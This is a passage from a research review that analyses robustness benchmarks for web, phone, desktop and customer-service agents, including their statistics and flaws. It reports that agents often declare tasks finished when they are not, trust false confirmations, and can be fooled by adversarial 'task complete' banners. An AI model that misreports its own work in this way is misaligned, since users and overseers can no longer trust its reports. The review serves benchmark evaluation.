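The grader checks a log of events instead of the page. The site logs an event whenever the agent does something meaningful, such as choosing a city or adding a ticket to the basket, and records details such as the date or the quantity. The agent succeeds if the log contains all the events that the task requires. The hotel site has four ways to set the number of guests: a popup, plus and minus buttons, a short list, and a row of buttons. All four log the same event, so one set of conditions can grade them all without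 rejecting correct work.

The benchmark has 65 canonical tasks and 87 variants made from 25 of those tasks. Of the variants, 82 change a single setting, which in 12 cases is a switch to a dark theme. The other five change three controls on the same screen. The team removed brand names, used neutral web addresses and invented authors and titles for the bookshop to make it harder for agents to rely on knowledge of well-known sites.

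Emelyanov and colleagues define a harness's sensitivity gap for a control as its pass rate on the canonical tasks that have a variant of that control, minus its pass rate on those variants. They have not published any of these gaps. Their leaderboard lists pass rates for 24 combinations of model and harness, from 7.9% to 82.2%, but each rate covers all 152 tasks together.

Once published, the gaps will need many runs to be reliable. Only five canonical hotel tasks have variants for the number of guests, with three variants each. If an agent passes about 80% of the time and runs once on each of the five canonical tasks and 15 variants, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about 21 points. Only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance, and the team ran each combination of model and harness only once.

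Most people would find both versions of these controls about equally easy, though typing a date means getting the format right, and an icon can be less clear than a labelled button. The two versions can differ more for an agent. Emelyanov and colleagues point out that a new control also changes the page's code, the number of actions and the positions on the screen. A score gap would show that the agent is sensitive to the control, but not whether it misunderstood the task or couldn't operate the new control.

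### Variants tested on people

*PrimBench*'s documentation describes 530 variants of 519 tasks on seven imitation sites, including copies of Gmail, Amazon and Reddit. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan et al., 2026) reports results for what appears to be the same benchmark, now called BreakingWeb, with one variant for each of the 519 tasks.

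The variants combine several of the methods above. Some change the site's content before the task starts, for example by adding emails that look like the right one. Others scramble timestamps on the server, return network errors, or make the page ignore the first few clicks. In one PrimBench example, the task is to star an email, and the server returns an error on the first two attempts but accepts the third. The rules require that a competent user be able to notice the problem and work around it with a limited number of extra actions.

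To check this, Yin and colleagues had people attempt 140 of the tasks on both the original and the altered sites. In each condition, each participant did the same task twice in a row, first without preparation and then after a reset. The six agents used the browser-use harness, which gives them the page as text, and could take at most 40 actions per run.

| Who | Original | Altered | Point drop |
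| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 |

The agents' scores dropped 1.8 to 2.8 times as much as people's did on the first attempt. Yin and colleagues emphasize the comparison with people's second attempt, where the agents' drops are three to five times as large. But the agents had only one attempt at each task and no memory of earlier runs, so the first attempt is the fairer comparison. The altered tasks are somewhat harder for everyone, which explains perhaps 10 points of the agents' 23-point drop. This estimate is rough because 10 points is only 14 of the 140 tasks,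 and its standard deviation from chance alone could be about 5 points.

On average, agents also failed 49.4% of the altered tasks whose original versions they had solved. This figure exaggerates the effect of the alterations because, like the CyberGym results, it covers only tasks that had already been solved once, while the point drops cover all the tasks.

The team also ran three of the models on screenshots alone. In that setting, GPT-5.4 passed 10.2% of the original tasks and 5.6% of the altered ones. Its drop shrank from 26.2 to 4.6 percentage points, but its relative drop barely changed, from 43% to 45%.

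The variants that caused the most failures falsify information. A network response indicates that an action succeeded, but the server never carries it out. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the Amazon copy, got the false confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order. Agents failed 70% of runs with such variants. People also trust confirmations, but their scores fell less. On the 20 tasks with variants that mainly require checking the result, people solved two fewer on the first attempt than on the original sites, a drop of 10 points. The six agents lost between 25 and 39 points on variants of this kind.

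Trusting the site too easily is part of a wider pattern of agents claiming success on unfinished tasks. In 75% of the six agents' failures that Yin and colleagues could classify, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. On WebPageBench, GPT-5.6 Luna in one harness declared all 152 tasks finished but had completed 59% of them. Under StressWeb's worst perturbations, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

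Yin and colleagues expect that agents would do better if they rechecked the site before declaring a task finished. Adding that advice to the prompt would be a simple way to test whether agents can't check their work or just don't. The refresh instruction was a similar test for GPT-4o on WebVoyager.

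## Apps with changed appearance and content

Two people with the same calendar app rarely see the same screen, because they choose different themes and have different appointments. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su et al., 2025) provides six small apps whose appearance and content can be changed. One agent's pass rate fell from 41% to 5% when the apps switched to a dark theme, but none of the changes had much effect on the two strongest agents. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) instead fills in phone tasks with random names and numbers, and *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu et al., 2026) interrupts desktop tasks with pop-ups and other annoyances. Of the papers in this section, only *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal et al., 2026) tests models from 2026. Its data suggest that an app's appearance and content affect these models much less than the choice of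 task does.

### Six apps built to be changed

Ullrich and colleagues wrote to-do list, calendar, messenger, map, shop and code editor apps in Python. Each app reads its colours, fonts, texts and data from YAML files, a plain-text format for settings, so a researcher can make a new version by editing a few lines. The grader compares the complete state of the apps with a target state. An agent that adds "Buy milk" to the to-do list but also deletes an appointment fails, though it would pass if the grader checked only for the new item.

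OpenApps argues that the copies of real websites used by WebArena and similar benchmarks are too complex for controlled changes to their design or content, so it uses small apps instead. A WebArena site can also need over 100 GB of memory, while OpenApps needs less than 10 MB, so the small apps make thousands of runs practical.

The apps imitate the basic functions of real products without their depth, and D'Oro and colleagues rate them as only partly realistic. The 15 tasks are simple, such as saving a place on the map, and take only a few steps. On ten longer tasks across several apps, GPT-4o earned only 22% of the available credit in the default version. The results are therefore little evidence of how a changed app affects long tasks.

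Each task ran in eight versions, including the default, and all six apps switched version together. Three versions change only the appearance:

- a dark theme
- a black-and-white theme
- a script font that is hard to read

The other four change the content:

- a German translation
- long descriptions
- misleading descriptions
- adversarial descriptions, such as a banner that says the task is already complete

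The appearance changes and the long descriptions preserve the information the agent needs. The German version also preserves all of it, but only for someone who reads German. The misleading and adversarial texts add false information. Ullrich and colleagues do not report testing any version with people.

### Results by agent

The team ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total. Most agents received screenshots and the accessibility tree, a text list of a page's buttons and fields. UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, received only screenshots. The table gives average pass rates over all 15 tasks, in percent.

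| Version | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 78 | 75 | 41 | 21 | 8 |
| Black and white | 82 | 77 | 42 | 29 | 5 |
| Script font | 84 | 76 | 43 | 23 | 3 |
| Dark theme | 81 | 69 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| German | 79 | 82 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Long descriptions | 82 | 78 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| Misleading descriptions | 79 | 75 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
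| Adversarial descriptions | 81 | 75 | 23 | 2 | 10 |

A sixth model, LLaVA-v1.6, never passed more than 4%. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

The dark theme was the only appearance change that seriously hurt performance, and it mostly affected UI-TARS. In half of its runs under the dark theme, UI-TARS opened an app unrelated to the task, compared with 5% of runs in the default version. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the lower contrast may be the cause, but their test at other screen resolutions makes this doubtful. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, UI-TARS's pass rate was 6% with the dark theme and 69% with the default one, but at 1280 × 720 the rates were 61% and 63%. Poor contrast should be at least as much of a problem at the lower resolution. The drop looks specific to one model at one resolution, and a test in a single version would have missed it or mistaken it for a general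 weakness.

The content changes had no consistent effect across agents. In German, Kimi-VL failed almost completely, UI-TARS did as well as in English, and Claude had its best score. Qwen2.5-VL's score nearly tripled with misleading descriptions, partly because it went from 6% to 100% on the task of opening a named page. The reason for that jump is unclear.

### Ranges from best to worst

The paper's best-known result is that Kimi-VL's average success varied from 63% to 4% across the eight versions, excluding tasks it failed in all of them. Over all 15 tasks, its pass rate varied from 29% to 2%. The default version, at 21%, is a more natural baseline than the best one. Kimi-VL scored 19 points lower on the worst version than on the default, which is still a loss of most of its score.

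The gap between the best and worst versions also tends to grow with the number of versions, even if all are equally hard. If each version's measured pass rate varies by chance, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the expected gap is about 1.1s with two versions, 2.8s with eight and 6.5s with a thousand. If the team spread its 10,000 runs evenly, each agent had about 180 runs per version, so a pass rate near 80% would have a standard deviation of up to 3 points. Eight equally hard versions would then differ by about 8 points from best to worst. GPT-4o's range was 6 points, which is no evidence of sensitivity. Claude's 13 points are somewhat more than chance would usually produce.

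Ranges for single tasks are even less reliable. GPT-4o's success at forwarding a message varied from 0% to 43%, but the published percentages look like results from about seven runs, so the range could be from no successes to three. The team also picked this task for its table because it had GPT-4o's largest range.

A range can also be small because an agent always fails. In another test, GPT-4o tried to add items to the to-do list under nine changes of font, colour or language. With the accessibility tree it passed every time, and with screenshots alone it never passed, so its range was zero in both cases.

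Averaged over the seven changed versions, UI-TARS scored about 13 points lower than on the default and Kimi-VL about 9 points lower, while GPT-4o scored 3 points higher and Claude and Qwen2.5-VL about 1 point higher. The average drop doesn't grow with the number of versions tried, but it hides the dark theme's effect on UI-TARS, so the score for each version is still worth reporting.

### Spread within one version and across versions

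Ullrich and colleagues also use a measure that accounts for chance. For each task, they score every pass as 1 and every failure as 0, then divide the standard deviation of the scores within one version by the standard deviation of the scores pooled from all versions.

With many runs, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the pooled results is the average variance from chance within a version plus the variance of the pass rate across versions, as in the calculation for randomly rewritten code. If an agent always passes in half of the versions and always fails in the other half, the standard deviation is 0 within each version and 0.5 overall. If it passes half the time in every version, both are 0.5 and their ratio is 1.

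For UI-TARS, Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the overall standard deviation was often more than twice the standard deviation within a single version. But a standard deviation calculated from a few runs tends to be too low, especially when successes are rare. If an agent passes a task 10% of the time in every version, three runs in one version give an average standard deviation of about 0.16 instead of the true 0.30. That alone could make the overall figure look almost twice as large as the within-version one. The team used three seeds per task with several wordings of each request, so the bias is probably smaller here, but it affects weak agents such as Qwen2.5-VL most.

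The measure also ignores direction. Qwen2.5-VL's improvement under misleading descriptions widens the spread just as a loss would.

### Phone tasks with random details

AndroidWorld contains 116 task templates for 20 real Android apps. One template asks the agent to create a note with a given name and text, then send the text to a given phone number. A seed determines the name, text and number at the start of the run. The agent gets half the credit if the note exists with the right text, and half if the message is in the phone's database. The generator passes the same values to the instruction and the grader, so the correct answer always matches the request.

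In AndroidWorld, the apps don't change, and every task starts on the same emulated phone with the clock set to 15 October 2023. The random values can still affect a task's difficulty, for instance by making the agent scroll to find an item or edit more entries. AndroidWorld has no canonical version to compare with, so it gives a spread of scores rather than a drop.

Rawles and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated model, with three seeds, and it passed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of tasks. With 116 tasks per run, chance gives each score a standard deviation of up to about 4 points, so the best and worst of three runs would typically differ by about 7 points even if every seed were equally hard. The observed gap of 6.9 points is therefore no evidence that the details set by the seed affect difficulty.

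In a second experiment, the team ran some tasks 20 times with one fixed seed and 20 times with different seeds. The agent failed every attempt to add or edit an entry with the fixed seed, but solved these tasks fairly often with different seeds. The difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and editing a note. A benchmark with one fixed instance per task can make an agent look incapable of something it can often do.

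Random values can also produce faulty tasks. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, warns that AndroidWorld's checks occasionally reject a valid way of doing a task or fail because of "brittle task parameterization". D'Oro and colleagues point out that no program checks in advance whether every random combination makes a solvable task.

### Disturbances on a desktop computer

OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks, such as editing documents and changing settings. Each task starts from the same state every time. Sun and colleagues made 3,321 variants by adding nine disturbances to each task, one at a time. The table gives the pass rates of two versions of UI-TARS, in percent.

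| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No disturbance | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Pop-up windows | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| Demand for a login | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| Overlapping app windows | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| App suddenly minimized | 20.8 | 15.2 |
| No network | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Stray click on another button | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Subtitles over the screen | 22.8 | 19.3 |
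| Marks drawn on the screen | 23.3 | 20.4 |

The first model averages 18.1% over the nine disturbances. The published average of 18.74% is higher because it includes the undisturbed score. With one run per task, the difference between two scores can have a standard deviation of up to about 3 points by chance alone, so only pop-ups, logins and the new resolution clearly hurt this model.

The login demand may not test ability, because the agent doesn't know the password. Sun and colleagues built an improved agent with a checker that spots such problems before the agent starts and asks for a fresh environment. This agent scored 20.2% in the login condition. Asking for help is sensible, but the agent then works in a repaired environment instead of coping with the fault. The team also trained the agent on 128 tasks from their benchmark, which may explain part of its advantage, including the 3.6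 points it gained on undisturbed tasks.

General-purpose models scored too low to reveal much. With a limit of only ten steps per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4.2% of the undisturbed tasks and GPT-4o passed 5.4%. D'Oro and colleagues report 70.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, so these results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would handle a pop-up.

### A script that never looks at the screen

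D'Oro and colleagues tested how far a benchmark with fixed starting states rewards memory. They recorded successful runs of a strong model and wrote a script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, the script passed 71.1% of tasks, slightly more than Opus 4.6, whose runs it copied. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, a script made from Gemini 3 Pro's runs passed 41.5%, while the model itself passed 32.7%.

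The script can score higher than the model it copies because it needs only one successful run of each task. If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k recorded runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a task that the model passes 30% of the time, five recordings give the script an 83% chance. The script has this advantage only if the environment reacts identically every time.

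The experiment supports the claim that memorizing the right action sequence would be enough to pass a fixed benchmark. The team goes further, concluding that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether that sequence is known. But the experiment doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had memorized anything, because the model, unlike the script, had no recordings to copy. Running Opus 4.6 on altered versions of the same OSWorld tasks would have tested this directly.

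### Phone apps with millions of configurations

The team's own benchmark, DigiWorld, has 387 task templates in 15 purpose-built Android apps. Each app has about ten data sets, ten visual themes and ten starting screens, and a configuration combines one of each with the details of a request. Programs check each configuration before any agent sees it, for example to make sure that a task to send money uses an account with enough in it. They also run the grader on the starting state and discard any configuration that already passes, so an agent can't score by doing nothing.

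The replay script passed only 6.9% of DigiWorld tasks, mostly simple ones where the right button is always in the same place. Opus 4.6 passed 45.7%. This is not comparable with its 70.6% on OSWorld, because the apps and tasks are different.

To see which changes matter, D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differ in only one respect, such as the theme, and averaged the absolute differences in pass rate. For Claude, the average difference was 19 points for the details of the request, 17 for the data, 16 for the theme and 14 for the starting screen. Across the three models they tested (Claude, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4), the averages were between 9 and 21 points.

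Chance inflates these numbers because absolute differences can't cancel out. If an agent passes a task half the time whatever the theme, one run with each of two themes will give different outcomes in half of all pairs. The average absolute difference is then 50 points, even though the theme has no effect.

The team's own analysis of the noise suggests much smaller effects. They estimate that true pass rates vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points between configurations of the same template, compared with about 25 points between templates in the same app. The 5-point figure is rough because the variation they observed between configurations was smaller than what they estimated chance alone would produce.

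## τ-bench with reordered data, failing tools and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well customer-service agents cope when their tools fail or return data in another format, and when customers' requests are reworded. On τ-bench's airline tasks, 13 agents kept an average of 97% of their pass rate with failing tools, 95% with changed data formats and 91% with reworded requests. Only the rewording clearly lowered scores, since chance alone could account for the other two drops. The tool failures reached the agents far less often than the study's 20% fault rate suggests.

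### Changed data formats

The study covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, all in the same tool-calling harness. In the format test, the facts in the database stay the same but the agent sees them in a different form. A flight record in the canonical version looks like this:

```json
{"flight_number": "HAL123",
 "scheduled_departure_time_est": "14:00:00",
 "status": "confirmed"}
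```

In the perturbed variant, the agent gets this instead:

```json
{"status": "success",
 "data": {"flightNumber": "HAL123",
          "scheduledDepartureTimeEst": "2:00 PM",
          "status": "CONFIRMED"}}
```

The field names have a new style, the time uses a 12-hour clock, the status is in capitals, and an outer layer reports that the call succeeded. Tool parameters change too. For example, `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId`. The agent sees the new name in the tool's definition, and the software restores the old one before the call reaches the database.

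The study's general definition of such changes includes reordering the fields, but its list of changes for τ-bench doesn't, and the fields in the record above stay in their original order.

These changes make up the medium level of three. The mild level changes only the naming style. The severe level also shortens `flight_number` to `flt_no`, adds irrelevant text and replaces `basic_economy` with `Y`. Airlines commonly use Y for ordinary economy, so this replacement could mislead an agent that knows the industry.

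Even the medium strength may sometimes change meaning. It can write 5 June in American format as 06/05, which many people would read as 6 May. Rabanser and colleagues describe restoring the parameter names but not the values, so an agent that copies a reformatted date into a flight search might find nothing.

### Failing tools

In the fault test, a program between the agent and its tools selects 20% of calls to receive a fault. Timeouts make up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%. The rest are incomplete, garbled or empty replies.

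However, according to the published pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Since 20% of calls fail initially, the agent gets an error on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a conversation with ten tool calls, the agent has a 19% chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 89% if every fault reached it.

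The errors are also easy to recover from, because these failed calls never run and the agent can safely repeat them. In a real system, a timeout can occur after the airline has booked the flight, and an agent that retries without checking books it twice.

### Reworded requests

GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task's instruction in the style of someone typing quickly, with abbreviations, missing capitals, small errors and sentence fragments. τ-bench gives the instruction to the simulated user rather than the agent, so the team also told the simulated user to keep using that style in later messages.

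The prompt told GPT-4o to preserve all the information. The only check the team describes for the output removes formatting leftovers and texts shorter than ten characters. Two of the published examples suggest this isn't enough. In an airline example, written at a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, a customer's three checked bags become "a few bags with me", three in total. An agent could take these for hand luggage and make the wrong booking.

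The other example comes from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that the study also used. In the original question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version names France and Paris, so the agent has less to work out. Rewording can therefore make a request harder or easier as well as change its style.

### A score that can't exceed 1

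Each test has its own robustness score, which is one minus the relative drop, with a cap at 1:

R = min(perturbed pass rate / canonical pass rate, 1)

An agent's overall robustness is the average of its three scores.

Besides hiding improvements, the cap makes averages too low. Suppose the new data formats have no effect. By chance, about half the agents would still do better than on the canonical version and half would do worse. The cap reduces the ratios above 1 to 1.00 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average falls below 1. If the uncapped ratio is normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation s, the average capped score is about 1 − 0.4s.

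### Results

The team publishes its results on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives scores for 13 agents on the 26 airline tasks that remained after the team removed faulty ones, and *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* does the same for all 50 tasks. The average canonical pass rate is 62.0% on the cleaned set and 44.4% on the original one.

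| Test | Cleaned: average score | Cleaned: lowest | Cleaned: agents at 1.00 | Original: average score | Original: lowest | Original: agents at 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing tools | 0.97 | 0.81 | 7 of 13 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 6 of 13 |
| Changed formats | 0.95 | 0.72 | 9 of 13 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 7 of 13 |
| Reworded requests | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1 of 13 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1 of 13 |

The format test seems to include only one run per task, because every score matches a whole number of passes out of 26 or 50. The lowest score, 0.72, matches 6 passes in 26 tasks for an agent with a canonical pass rate of 32.1%. One more pass would have raised it to 0.84.

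With so few runs, s can be as high as about 0.17 for an agent that passes 62% of the time. The average score could then be as low as 0.93 even if the changes had no effect, and the actual average was 0.95. For failing tools, assuming five runs per task as in the canonical version, the same calculation gives 0.96, and the actual average was 0.97. Neither result is evidence that the agents performed worse because of the changes.

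The rewording results are different. If rewording had no effect, about half of the 13 agents should have reached 1.00, and the chance that at most one would is about 0.2%. But all the agents got the same reworded requests, so a few requests that lost information could have lowered every agent's score.

Princeton HAL also has pages for individual agents. The pages for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5.2 (xhigh), which uses a very high reasoning setting, come from the edition with 13 agents. Those for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku come from a newer edition with 15. All the figures below are for the cleaned tasks.

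| Agent | Canonical pass rate | Failing tools | Changed formats | Reworded requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 67.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.872 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.000 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

The study describes five canonical runs per task, but the pass rates in the newer edition are consistent with only three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 passes in 78 runs, and its format score corresponds to 19 passes in 26. The drop is 6.4 points, but the difference can have a standard deviation of up to about 9 points from chance alone. That drop is too small to conclude that GPT-5.5 is sensitive to data formats but GPT-5.2 (xhigh) isn't.

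### The faulty airline tasks

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set, some answer keys contain wrong passenger details, and others require actions that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that the customer isn't allowed to cancel. Some task descriptions are ambiguous, and some requests are impossible because they refer to past dates.

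If no agent could pass the faulty tasks, including them would shrink the drop in percentage points but leave the robustness score unchanged. For example, a fall from 80% to 70% on the 26 good tasks would become a fall from 41.6% to 36.4% on all 50. The drop would shrink from 10 points to 5.2, but the robustness score would be 0.875 in both cases.

Agents pass some of the faulty tasks. The averages for the two sets imply a pass rate of about 25% on the 24 removed tasks, assuming that both cover the same agents and comparable runs. Some of these passes may come from luck or even from agents' mistakes. To pass a task that requires a forbidden cancellation, an agent must break the policy. If a reworded request makes the agent follow the policy, the grader records a failure and the robustness score falls.

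GPT-5.2 (xhigh) may show this effect. On the cleaned tasks, rewording the requests cut its average passes from 17.6 to 15.7, a loss of 1.9. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives a rewording score of 0.844 on the original set, a loss of 4.0 from 25.8 passes. The faulty tasks therefore accounted for more than half of the loss, although they provided less than a third of the passes. These numbers are too small to be sure, and the cleaning made little difference to the average rewording score (0.91 against 0.89). Rabanser and colleagues also found that robustness doesn't reliably improve on the cleaned tasks.

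### Why the drops are so small

Model strength alone doesn't explain the high robustness scores, because Claude 3 Haiku fails four out of five cleaned tasks and still has nearly perfect robustness scores. Even a weak model can easily read `flightNumber` instead of `flight_number`, particularly when the tool definitions use the same style.

The mildness of the tests explains more. If conversations have ten tool calls, even an agent that failed every conversation in which it saw an error would keep about 81% of its passes in the fault test. Apart from chance, the share of passes kept can therefore vary only between about 0.81 and 1.00. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 0.806 is about what we would expect from an agent that never recovers from an error, though its loss of 8 points could also be chance.

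Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but are vulnerable to superficial rewording. However, the rewording affected every conversation, while errors may have reached only about one in five. GPT-4o's browsing scores collapsed when Kara and colleagues made pages fail to load, which suggests that faults can do much more damage when the agent can't avoid them. Rabanser and colleagues note that their format changes leave out common disruptions such as reorganized databases and new versions of a company's tools.

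*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies the strength of both perturbations and faults and combines them with repeated runs. Testing several strengths would show whether an agent's score stays at 1.00 because it is robust or because the test is too easy. For τ-bench, the team could start by passing every injected fault on to the agent.

An agent passes 38% of the original airline tasks by doing nothing, which also limits how far scores can fall. An agent that normally passes 58.4% would still score 0.65 (38/58.4) if a perturbation stopped it from acting. Four of the 13 agents have canonical pass rates below 38% on this set. They would pass more tasks by doing nothing, and the cap would set their score at 1.00.

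High scores on these three tests, like those on the reworded issues in SchrodingerRepo, are not evidence against memorization. An agent that had memorized which flight a customer should end up on could use that knowledge in all three.

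## τ-bench with different users and policies

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so researchers can alter the customer as well as the data and the tools. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) altered the customers and the tools in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Average pass rates fell by about 7 points when customers were vague, contradictory or distracted, and by about 22 points when tools returned bad results. Even an unaltered simulated customer is easier to deal with than a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the same agent passed 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Changing the policy document is a different kind of test because it can change which action is correct.

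### The simulated user as part of the environment

The agent can look up an order in the database, but it has to learn from the customer what they want. If the simulated user playing the customer Mei Davis states all her wishes in the first message, the task is easier than if the agent has to ask for each detail, even though the script, database and grader are the same.

The simulated user can also make a task impossible, for example by asking for something that contradicts its script. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who introduced τ²-bench, had annotators check 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1. It made mistakes in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. The mistakes made success impossible in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. Extra instructions for the simulated user, such as to be impatient or contradictory,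 could make impossible conversations more common and lower the agent's score through no fault of its own.

### Customers who can act on the system

τ²-bench adds a telecom help desk where the customer has tools too. In one task, John Smith's phone has no service because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent can read his account but can't touch the phone, so it has to ask him to check the settings, switch off airplane mode and reinsert the card. The simulated user has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone. The phone's actual state determines what these tools return, so the simulated user has less to make up. Only 6% of telecom conversations contained a mistake that ruled out success.

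A program builds the telecom tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the actions that fix it and a check on the result. The program confirms that the checks pass after all the fixes and not before. It produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Barres and colleagues also ran these tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and direct use of the phone's tools. Pass rates were lower with the customer, by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. The fault and the success test were the same in both versions, so the gap reflects the difficulty of guiding someone else, plus any mistakes by the simulated customer.

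### How AgentNoiseBench generates noise

Wang and colleagues sorted problems from real conversation logs into five types of user noise and five types of tool noise. The examples in the table all involve a customer who asks how many suitcases a reservation includes. The correct tool result lists an economy ticket with one free bag. The last column gives the average drop in points on τ²-bench's retail tasks, calculated from the published scores of 17 model configurations for user noise and 16 for tool noise.

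| Noise type | Example | Point drop, retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User: ambiguous instructions | The customer doesn't mention the reservation | 18 |
| User: inconsistent instructions | The customer thinks the limit is either one or three suitcases | 14 |
| User: topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats | 10 |
| User: redundant information | The customer asks the same question twice | 8 |
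| User: boundary probing | The customer asks whether one extra suitcase would be accepted | 6 |
| Tool: execution failure | The reservation system returns an error | 40 |
| Tool: incomplete response | The ticket class is missing | 33 |
| Tool: erroneous output | The result shows first class and three bags | 24 |
| Tool: misleading signal | A note claims that passengers can often bring extra bags for free | 20 |
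| Tool: redundant information | The result includes timestamps and debugging codes | 7 |

A language model writes the noise, following a system prompt that the team tuned automatically. The tuning lowers the score of a fixed reference agent (the paper gives o3 as an example) as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The team then uses this same prompt for every model, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the model being tested. The noise types come from real logs, but the tuning favours damaging examples, so the score drops are likely to be larger than ordinary noise would cause.

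The solvability constraint is important, but the description of the method gives no procedure for checking it. If the reservation tool always falsely reports first class and three bags, and no other source gives the right answer, even an ideal agent would tell the customer the wrong number of bags. If only the first call returns false data, a careful agent could notice a contradiction and check again. Similarly, if a customer says "one bag" and later "three bags" without settling the matter, the agent has to guess which number the grader counts as correct.

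### Drops by model

The team tested 24 models on a quarter of the tasks from τ²-bench and from VitaBench, whose tasks include deliveries and in-store services. They ran each task four times. The table gives pass rates in percent for six configurations that reason at length before answering, and the average across all 25 configurations in the published results.

| Model | τ²-bench: original | Noisy user | Noisy tools | VitaBench: original | Noisy user | Noisy tools |
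| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 87 | 78 | 56 | 47 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
| GLM-4.6 | 75 | 68 | 56 | 49 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 41 | 41 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 55 | 37 | 49 | 38 | 34 |
| Average of 25 configurations | 64 | 56 | 42 | 41 | 33 | 32 |

Noisy users lowered τ²-bench scores by 2 to 12 points, and noisy tools lowered them by 13 to 31. The paper's headline average drop of 20.8% is relative, combines both kinds of noise, and includes search tasks. The team tuned the noise to make the reference agent fail. If that agent was indeed o3, it is odd that o3 lost the least on τ²-bench under noisy tools and tied for the smallest loss under noisy users.

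Wang and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning does not make agents robust, and that reasoning models often treat noise as meaningful and build an explanation around it. Their τ²-bench scores are more mixed. With extended reasoning, the drop from noisy tools was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (16 points instead of 23) but larger for Qwen3-Max (31 instead of 23).

The detailed results by noise type are less trustworthy than the overall pattern. On the airline tasks, 15 of the 16 scores for ambiguous customers are identical to those for misleading tool results, and the other differs by 0.1 points. The scores for boundary probing are identical to those without noise in all 16 configurations. Separate experiments with random outcomes would not match this closely, so the published tables probably contain copying errors. GPT-4.1's score on VitaBench's delivery tasks without noise also differs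 between two tables (38.0% and 48.6%).

In the retail results, the five types of user noise rank in exactly the same order for all 17 configurations, although redundant information and boundary probing differ by only about 2 points on average. Each score comes from about 28 tasks run four times, so chance should have reversed those two for some configurations. The retail drops in the table above may be reasonable rough estimates, but they aren't reliable enough to rank the noise types. They also conflict with the paper's summary, which describes the drops from ambiguity as minor.

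### Giving the customer a personality

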